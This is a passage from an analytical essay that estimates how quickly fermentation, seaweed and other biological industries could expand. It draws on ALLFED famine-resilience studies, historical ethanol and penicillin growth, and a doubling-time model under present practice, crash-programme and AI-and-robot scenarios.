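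Protein from hydrogen would expand more slowly because each factory also needs equipment to make the gas. *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2021) assumes the same budget and round-the-clock construction. In the model, hydrogen-fed bacteria supply 3 to 10 percent of the world's protein needs after a year and all of them after about 3 to 10 years. Making the hydrogen with electricity would take 30 to 48 percent of the world's electricity use. Making it from coal instead would take 7 to 11 percent of current coal production.

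#### Converting paper mills

Converting a factory can be much faster than building one. Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2021) compared the equipment in existing factories with the equipment needed to turn wood or straw into sugar, in *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*. Measured by cost, a paper mill already has 85 percent of the required equipment, and a brewery has 38 percent.

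Throup and colleagues allowed four weeks to organise the work and 19 weeks to convert a mill, so sugar production would begin after about five months. After nine months, the converted factories would supply 28 percent of the world's calories, although people couldn't healthily get much more than a quarter of their calories from sugar.

The number of suitable factories limits how long this can continue. By the study's figures, all the world's paper mills running at full capacity would supply about 28 percent of calories. Converting biorefineries and breweries as well would raise the total to around 70 percent after about four years. After the first nine months, output would therefore take about two and a half years to double.

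These times are probably optimistic for the first mills. Throup and colleagues assumed that the process would need no further development, but the companies that built large plants to make ethanol from maize stalks struggled for years with the same kind of material. The researchers also counted some of the mills' existing equipment as adequate, though they acknowledged it would probably need upgrades. Their formula for construction times, fitted to British factories, explained only about half the variation even after they removed some outliers.

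#### Seaweed farms

Seaweed, which needs no fermenter, could grow by up to 15 percent a day in the best areas after a disaster, according to ALLFED's *Seaweed Infographic*. At that rate, it would double every five days. ALLFED estimates that farms could expand within nine months to supply the equivalent of up to 45 percent of human food needs.

If the seaweed's growth rate were the only limit, this expansion would take much less than nine months. Supplying 45 percent of the world's calories might require about 1.2 billion tonnes of dry seaweed a year, and farms now produce about 4 million. The increase is a little over eight doublings, which would take six weeks at the maximum growth rate and about 12 weeks at half that rate. Expanding over nine months means one doubling every 33 days. In the underlying simulations, the main limit was how quickly people could build new farms.

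Seaweed farmers need rope, buoys and anchors. Suppose a farm yields 20 dry tonnes per hectare a year and its lines are one metre apart, with rope that weighs 20 grams per metre. Producing 1.2 billion tonnes a year would then take 60 million hectares of sea, an area the size of Ukraine, and 12 million tonnes of rope. The world makes more than 80 million tonnes of synthetic fibre a year, which would be enough raw material, but ropemakers use only a small part of it and would need many more machines to twist the rest into rope. Crews would also have to set up an average of more than 200,000 hectares of farms every day for nine months. Rope could easily run short first, and boats and anchors might run short soon after.

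The equipment is simple and cheap. *Seaweed Cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that seaweed would cost $400 to $450 per dry tonne in a severe nuclear winter. People couldn't eat most of it directly, because iodine limits seaweed to 10 to 15 percent of the diet without further processing, according to the University of Canterbury. The rest could become animal feed or fuel.

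#### How the four models compare

| Food source | Time to start production | Share of human needs after about a year | Later expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein from methane | 31 weeks | 7–11% of protein | All protein in 2.5–4.5 years |
| Protein from hydrogen | Round-the-clock construction after 4 weeks of planning | 3–10% of protein | All protein in 3–10 years |
| Sugar from converted factories | 23 weeks for paper mills | 28% of calories, after 9 months | About 70% of calories after 4 years |
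| Seaweed | Depends on farm equipment | Equivalent of up to 45% of food, after 9 months | Limited by iodine as human food |

All four models start from a large industrial economy and use its existing factories, builders or materials. They therefore describe how quickly an economy could redirect its capacity towards biology, and are much weaker evidence about how quickly a biological industry could grow once it had used up that capacity.

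### Current targets and forecasts

Governments are planning for much slower growth. India's government valued the country's bioeconomy at $165.7 billion in 2024 and wants it to reach $300 billion by 2030, which would mean doubling every seven years. McKinsey projects the same doubling time for biotechnology worldwide.

Most recent plans set targets for spending rather than capacity. The European Commission's bioeconomy strategy of November 2025 includes an alliance of companies that would buy €10 billion of bio-based products by 2030. In April 2025, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asked for at least $15 billion over five years. In ALLFED's models, spending would reach $15 billion every 11 days.

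Official targets have a mixed record. India planned to replace a fifth of its petrol with ethanol by 2030, later brought the date forward, and met the target in 2025. Its fuel ethanol supply grew from about 0.4 billion litres in 2013–14 to about 7 billion ten years later, doubling every 2.4 years. Guaranteed prices and surplus sugar helped, as they had in Brazil.

Forecasts for fuel from straw and wood were much too high. In 2012 the US Department of Agriculture cited a projected world capacity of 40 billion litres for 2020. Throup and colleagues put the actual figure at about 1.4 billion litres, less than 4 percent of the projection. The ethanol industries that met their targets used familiar crops and processes, while the makers of fuel from straw first had to get a new process working.

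### How much abundant labour would have changed

None of these industries grew as fast as it physically could have, because workers were expensive, investors wanted a profit, and customers would buy only so much. AI might remove the problem of expensive labor and make profit and demand much less important as limits on growth.

The objection that demand limited growth is strongest for ethanol and single-cell protein. American ethanol stopped growing mainly because drivers couldn't use more of it, so its 49-year doubling time is almost no evidence of how fast distilleries could be built. ICI made its protein from methanol, which was too expensive compared with soybeans, but a government that needed protein at any price could have kept building plants. Brazil's fastest years of ethanol growth are more informative, because output still took 18 months to double when the state provided cheap credit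 and a guaranteed buyer.

Even industries that depend on human workers can raise output quickly when priorities change, as they do in wartime. Throup and colleagues cite American carmakers, whose output of war goods rose 2.4-fold between January and July 1942, a doubling time of less than five months for an industry that was already huge. But the carmakers had stopped making cars and were using their existing factories for war work, so they could not have kept up that rate for long.

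Throup and colleagues estimate that doubling the workers on a building site would shorten construction by only 13 percent, because crowding and poor coordination would make each worker 43 percent less productive. Working around the clock shortens it by about two-thirds. Robots could do that without the mistakes tired people make, and might also coordinate better in crowded spaces. They wouldn't need the five or six months of training that new factory workers received in the First World War.

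AI could also find better strains sooner. Penicillin producers had to wait until someone found a better strain on a moldy melon, whereas an AI system could test thousands of candidates or design new ones. This might have achieved several years of improvement in months. But the same gain could not be repeated, so a company that had already increased its output sixfold would need more tanks to do so again.

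Some historical limits on growth had little to do with labour. New processes failed in ways their designers hadn't predicted, and penicillin makers sometimes lost whole batches when refining went wrong. The makers of paraffin yeast had to show that animals could eat it safely for long periods, which takes months however many scientists are available. Governments could skip such tests in an emergency, but they would then discover any harm only after building the factories.

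Equipment suppliers would still have to expand before the industry could grow faster, though robots could help them expand. Feedstock supply is harder to speed up, because crops need land and a growing season. If robots had built American distilleries fast enough for ethanol output to double every six months, the industry would have grown from its 2002 size to its 2010 size in 16 months. It would then have been using 40 percent of the maize crop, and the next doubling would have taken most of the rest.

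## Estimating the doubling time of the whole base

The industries in the last section bought their tanks, pumps and motors from much larger industries, which could fill the orders easily. A biological base that kept doubling would eventually need everything those suppliers could make. It could delay this by using timber, bioplastic and other grown materials in its factories.

### Which parts of a fermentation plant organisms could supply

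| Component | What organisms could supply | What would still come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Timber frame, walls and roof | Foundations, metal connectors |
| Vessels | Wooden vats, plastic bags, plastic tanks wrapped in grown fibre | Seals, fittings, anything that has to withstand steam |
| Pipes | Plastic pipe for cold water and waste | Steam lines, valves |
| Pumps and compressors | Plastic casings, lubricating oil | Motors, shafts, bearings |
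| Heat exchangers | Thin plastic tubes | Metal parts for hot or high-pressure duty |
| Sensors and controls | Casings | Chips, electrodes, wires |
| Power supply | Wood or other fuel | Boilers, turbines, generators, cables |

The building is the easiest part to grow. Builders have put up timber towers more than 80 metres tall, although these stand on concrete and rely on steel connectors. Bacteria can also make a kind of masonry. *Emerging Chemical and Biological Materials Technologies in the Extraplanetary Environment*, a 2026 review of materials for use beyond Earth, describes "biobricks" made by bacteria that bind imitation Martian soil with calcium carbonate.

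Vessels are harder. Some Scottish distilleries still ferment in wooden vats that hold tens of thousands of litres, but nobody can fully sterilise wood, so wooden vats suit alcohol better than drugs or protein.

Plastic is more promising. The Brazilian company Braskem has made polyethylene from sugarcane ethanol since 2010, and this polyethylene is chemically the same as the kind in ordinary pipes and bags. Other plastics come more directly from organisms. Factories make polylactic acid (PLA) from plant sugar, and some bacteria store polyhydroxyalkanoates (PHAs) inside their cells.

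Wordsworth, Quayum and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of printed PLA and PHA samples in *Biomaterials for organically generated habitats beyond Earth*. The PLA broke at an average stress of 28 megapascals and the PHA at 9. The 200-cubic-metre steel tank described earlier, 4 metres wide and 16 metres tall, would have to withstand about 160 kilopascals of water pressure at the bottom. The wall thickness needed is the pressure times the radius, divided by the stress the material can safely bear. With a safety factor of four, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick if made of PLA and 14 centimetres if made of PHA, compared with less than 3 millimetres for steel.

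Fibres are much stronger than solid plastic. *Mars Seed* (Stork, Greene and colleagues, 2026), a design for a bioplastic factory on Mars, uses woven PHA straps to hold in the air of a living space. The design relies on laboratory fibres that broke at 740 megapascals. Straps that strong, with an average thickness of 1.7 millimetres, could hold the same tank together around a watertight plastic bag. They would have to bear the load for years without stretching, and nobody has built a large fermenter this way.

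Operators usually sterilise tanks with steam at about 121 °C, but PLA softens at around 60 °C. Manufacturers can sterilise plastic bags with radiation instead, but that takes equipment no organism can supply. Plastic also conducts heat so poorly that a tube wall 0.2 mm thick resists heat flow about as much as 15 mm of stainless steel. A plastic heat exchanger would therefore need more surface area.

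Algae can replace part of the plastic. According to *Unlocking 3D printing technology for microalgal production and application*, one printed plastic containing algae was as strong in tension as versions containing wood or bamboo, but adding algae weakened another plastic.

Organisms can supply fuel for the power plant. Humbird's yeast factory uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of yeast for compressing air and chilling, or 42 million kilowatt-hours a year. A wood-fired power station could supply that by burning roughly 28,000 tonnes of dry wood. But the boiler, turbine and generator would still be metal.

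Most of the plant, measured by cost, would still not be grown. The six production tanks account for only about 7 percent of the cost of the yeast factory. Even if organisms supplied the tanks, the building and much of the piping, those parts would account for perhaps a third of the cost. This estimate is generous, because much of the money spent on these parts pays for labour and fabrication.

### Habitats and factories that make their own plastic

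Wordsworth and colleagues also tested whether algae could live in a bioplastic container. They printed a small chamber with PLA walls 1 millimetre thick, sealed it with wax and resin, and put it in a vacuum chamber with a thin, Mars-like atmosphere of carbon dioxide. The alga *Dunaliella tertiolecta* grew almost as well as it did in a flask at normal pressure. Its growth rate peaked at about 0.9 per day, a doubling time of 18 hours.

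The researchers bought the plastic for the chamber rather than making it from algae, and they also bought the printer, lamp, pumps and sensors. In an announcement from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Wordsworth described a further step, still only a proposal, in which algae would supply the plastic for more habitats. Making PLA from algae would require extracting sugar, fermenting it to lactic acid, and usually heating the acid to at least 150 °C with a metal catalyst.

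Wordsworth and colleagues estimated how fast such habitats could spread with the equation

dA/dt = A(εG − D)

A is the habitat's area, and ε is the share of the algae's weight that becomes plastic. G is the weight of algae the habitat grows in a year, divided by the weight of its walls. D is the share of the walls that wears out each year. A square metre of habitat would grow 22 grams of algae a day and have walls weighing 1.25 kilograms, so G would be about 6.4 per year. If the walls lasted a year, D would be 1.

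At least 16 percent of the algae would therefore have to become plastic just to replace worn walls. If 25 percent did, the area would grow at 0.6 per year and double every 14 months. Wordsworth and colleagues give one to two years as the shortest doubling time, assuming nothing else limits growth. Even if only the plastic is counted, the habitat takes hundreds of times as long to double as the algae do at their fastest.

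*Mars Seed* includes the machinery. It is a paper design for 20 tonnes of equipment that would make plastic from ice, soil and carbon dioxide. Electricity would turn the carbon dioxide into acetate, and bacteria in four 1,000-litre tanks would eat the acetate and store plastic in their cells. The plant would make about 14 kilograms of cells a day, containing 10 kilograms of plastic. It would purify the plastic from half the cells and use the other half whole.

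| Equipment | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power supply | 6.0 |
| Machines that turn carbon dioxide into acetate and oxygen | 3.6 |
| Tanks, centrifuge and plastic purification | 2.95 |
| Machines that make the habitats | 2.0 |
| Water, soil and transport equipment | 2.95 |
| Plumbing, controls and spares | 2.5 |

Biological processing accounts for only 15 percent of the plant's mass. Each of the four bacterial tanks weighs 550 kilograms, of which 200 kilograms is the steel shell and the rest is pumps, instruments and a frame. If plastic could replace the steel in all four shells, it would replace 4 percent of the plant's mass.

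The plant would take 2,000 days, or five and a half years, to make its own weight in plastic. Stork and colleagues don't propose that it copy itself, and plastic couldn't replace a reactor or a motor. A plant on Earth would also be lighter, because it could use air, water and fertiliser that people already supply. The design is still useful evidence of how much machinery the cells need. It also shows where grown materials work well, since the habitat shells would be 87 percent soil and only 13 percent bacterial cells. The habitats would still need airlocks and valves, which the design leaves out.

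### How the non-grown share limits growth

Suppose a biological base buys pumps from an industry that isn't growing, and its first orders take 0.1 percent of that industry's output. If the number of pumps it needs doubles each time the base does, then after ten doublings it needs 1,024 times as many, slightly more than the industry makes. From then on, the base cannot grow faster than the supply of pumps.

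Replacing some of the pumps with grown materials would delay this limit only slightly. If each plant needed half as many pumps, the base could double once more before reaching it. Cutting the whole non-grown share by a third would add about 0.6 of a doubling. Even making each plant 99 percent grown would add fewer than seven doublings, which would take less than seven weeks in an industry that doubled every week.

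The base's initial share of the market matters in the same way. The world makes so much ordinary steel that a small biological industry could double many times before it ran short of steel. Large air compressors are more specialised, and a base that started by using 10 percent of the supply would need all of it after 3.3 doublings.

Suppliers can grow too. If the base grows at the rate λ and the supplier at the slower rate g, a base that starts with 0.1 percent of the supplier's output reaches the limit after

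ln(1,000) / (λ − g)

years. A base that doubled every six months or so, at 1.3 per year, would get there in about 5.4 years if the supplier grew by 3 percent a year. If the supplier doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

In an automated economy, some suppliers could expand much faster than that. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, from Binder's series, gives a payback time of about four weeks for machine-tool makers and under three weeks for steelmakers. These figures count only how long an industry must run to make enough of its own product for another unit of capacity, including the amount its suppliers need. The whole modelled economy takes about seven months to double, because every industry also needs other industries' products. A biological base that depended on this economy for pumps and chips could outgrow it for a while, but not indefinitely.

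### A growth formula with several inputs

Until the base reaches such a limit, its growth depends on its payback time and on the lag between each input and the opening of the new plant. The single-lag formula in the section on the case for slower growth assumes this lag is the same for every input, but a company pays for the design years before it pays for the first batch of sugar.

Let K be the base's capacity, measured so that one unit produces one unit of net output a year. P is the payback time in years, so each new unit of capacity costs P units of output. The owners commit a share sᵢ of that cost to input i τᵢ years before the capacity opens, and the shares add up to 1.

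If the base grows steadily at the rate λ, then τᵢ years from now it will be e^(λτᵢ) times as large and will be adding λKe^(λτᵢ) of capacity a year. The owners have to commit input i for that capacity now, at a cost of sᵢPλKe^(λτᵢ) a year. Adding up all the inputs gives their total spending, which equals K if they reinvest everything. Dividing both sides by K leaves

1 = λ·P·Σ sᵢ·e^(λτᵢ)

where Σ means "add up over all the inputs". With one input, this is the earlier formula. For example, if the payback time and the lag are both one year, it becomes λe^λ = 1. The solution is 0.567 per year, a doubling time of about 1.2 years.

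### Three scenarios

The shares and lags below are rough assumptions based on the earlier evidence. The equipment share comes from Humbird's yeast factory, whose total cost is 4.5 times the price of its equipment. The other shares are typical of process plants.

| Input | Share of cost | Lag, present practice | Lag, crash programme | Lag, abundant AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 15% | 30 months | 9 months | 3.5 months |
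| Site and building | 20% | 20 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| Tanks and other equipment | 22% | 18 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Pipes, wiring and installation | 33% | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Commissioning and first supplies | 10% | 2 months | 1 month | 0.5 months |

The yeast factory's payback time of 3.7 years represents present practice. The formula then gives a growth rate of 0.20 per year and a doubling time of 3.4 years. If the full three-year delay from decision to production had applied to every input, the doubling time would have been 4.2 years.

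The crash programme uses existing technology but builds around the clock. It also runs its tanks continuously at their oxygen limit, which would make 2.8 times as much yeast. In García Martínez and colleagues' model of methane factories, building around the clock raises labour costs by 47 percent. If the whole cost of the yeast factory rose by that much, the extra output would still cut its payback time to about two years, which gives a doubling time of 20 months.

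The third scenario assumes light, modular plants that robots can build in about three and a half months. Its seven-month payback time comes from the earlier calculation in which a yeast tank made 6.5 times as much at no extra cost. The resulting doubling time is 6.4 months. All three doubling times are rough calculations that no published study gives, and the third depends on an especially optimistic payback time.

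Gas-fed plants would need no farmland, but they don't pay for themselves that quickly today. García Martínez and colleagues based their costs on an industry estimate of $251 million for a factory making about 108,000 tonnes of protein a year. An oxygen plant and other adjustments raise this to the $329 million mentioned earlier.

They expect the protein to sell in shops for $3 to $5 per kilogram. If the factory received $2 per kilogram and spent half of that on gas, power and other running costs, it would earn about $100 million a year and pay for itself in 3.3 years. Cutting that to seven months would take nearly a sixfold improvement. The model already assumes that a kilogram of methane yields 0.8 kilograms of cells, compared with about half a kilogram in the earlier estimate.

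An even more optimistic case, with a payback time of 0.3 years and a single lag of three months, gives a doubling time of about four months. The methane factory's payback time would have to fall by a factor of eleven to reach 0.3 years. Doubling every week with the lags in the last column of the table would require a payback time of about a minute and a half.

### Including farms and sugar mills

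In these scenarios, the base buys sugar or gas from existing suppliers. Once it needs more than they can supply, it also has to build farms and mills, which changes the third scenario more than the first.

The yeast factory costs about $4,000 per tonne of annual output, and each tonne of yeast requires two tonnes of sugar. Suppose a sugar mill costs $1,000 per tonne of annual output, and clearing and planting a hectare of cane costs $5,000. Supplying the sugar for each tonne of yeast a year would then take about $2,000 for the mill and $1,400 for the land. If the factory earned $1,100 a year per tonne of yeast and the farm and mill together earned $350, the payback time of the whole chain would be 5.1 years. With present lags, the chain would double every 4.4 years.

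Better fermenters would not reduce these extra costs, because each tonne of yeast would still need the same mill and land. If the factory made 6.5 times as much yeast, its own cost per tonne would fall to about $600, but the whole chain would take 2.8 years to pay for itself and 2.1 years to double, even with robot construction. If robots also made mills and land clearing four times cheaper, the doubling time would fall to about ten months, or to nearly a year if we include the effect of the first cane taking a year to grow.

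A base that runs on hydrogen would have to build power plants instead. Growing as much protein as the yeast factory makes would take about 430 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 49 megawatts on average. Solar panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, so at about $1 per rated watt, the panels alone would cost nearly $250 million. Even if the hydrogen-fed protein factory cost no more than the yeast factory and had no running costs, paying for the factory and the panels would take more than seven years at the same selling price. Binder's thin solar film might make the panels far cheaper, but the base would still have to build the electrolysers.

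A base that needs feedstock from new farms or power plants would therefore probably take about a year to double, even with abundant robots. Six months is more plausible for a base still small enough to run on sugar, straw or gas that others already produce.

### What matters most in the calculation

The table shows how the doubling times change when either the payback time or all the lags are halved.

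| Scenario | Original estimate | Half the payback time | Half of every lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Crash programme | 20 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Abundant AI and robots | 6.4 months | 3.8 months | 5.7 months |

In all three cases, shortening the payback time helps more than shortening construction. Real plants take years to pay for themselves, so their owners gain more by making plants cheaper than by opening them a few months sooner. The earlier finding that faster cells do little for an industry with long construction times applies when the payback time is already a few days or weeks.

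Under present practice, halving the cost of installation or equipment shortens the doubling time more than halving any single lag. Halving the cost of pipes, wiring and installation saves between four and five months, and halving the cost of equipment saves about three and a half. Halving the lag for design and permits saves only 1.4 months, and halving any other single lag saves less. Robots might therefore help most by making installation cheaper, although they would also shorten the lags.

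One very slow input can outweigh all of this. In the third scenario, if 1 percent of a plant's cost goes on timber from eucalyptus trees planted six years ahead, the doubling time rises from 6.4 months to nearly 11. The owners could avoid the delay by cutting existing trees or using steel, so a fast-growing biological base would sometimes grow faster with fewer grown materials. A special compressor part that took a year to arrive would raise the doubling time only to 6.8 months, even if it made up 5 percent of the cost.

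### Organisms that need no plant

The formula is less useful for organisms that can grow without a factory, such as duckweed, seaweed or the proposed flies. Their numbers can double in days while they have food and space. Once those run out, they grow only as fast as people or machines can provide more.

If one hectare of duckweed doubled every two days, it would cover an area equal to the world's cropland in about two months. Ponds 20 centimetres deep over that area would hold about 3,200 cubic kilometres of water, somewhat less than people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers in a year. Builders would have to prepare and fill half of the ponds in the last two days.

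Animals don't collect sunlight, so the growth of their feed supply limits their own. If farms and mills took a year to double, a population of flies living on their output would eventually take a year to double too, even though each fly matures in a week. The seaweed farms in ALLFED's model would double about every 33 days, but only while existing factories could supply the rope.

### What the estimates leave out

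The formula assumes unlimited land. A base that started with the 5,000 hectares of cane behind one yeast factory and doubled every year would need all the world's cropland after about 18 years. It would have to compete with food growers for land well before then.

Falling prices could slow growth much sooner. If the price of yeast fell 20 percent, from $2.50 to $2 per kilogram, the factory's earnings would fall by nearly half. Its payback time would rise to 6.7 years and its doubling time, under present practice, to 5.5 years. A planned economy could ignore prices, but it would still have to decide whether more yeast was worth the steel needed for new plants. If the owners spent half their earnings on something other than new plants, the industry would take six years to double.

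Contamination wastes feedstock as well as time. If the yeast factory lost one batch in ten but still paid for the molasses and energy, its payback time would rise to 4.7 years and its doubling time to 4.1 years. If one plant in five never worked, the doubling time in the third scenario would rise from 6.4 to 7.6 months.

Existing stocks, by contrast, can let a young industry grow faster than the formula's rate. That rate is what a base could sustain by building its own new capacity, but a young industry can also use factories, materials and money that others have already accumulated. Suppose it has one plant and takes over ten suitable factories, converting them all in five months. It would then be 11 times as large, a gain of about three and a half doublings. Its next doubling would take much longer unless it could find another 11 factories to convert.
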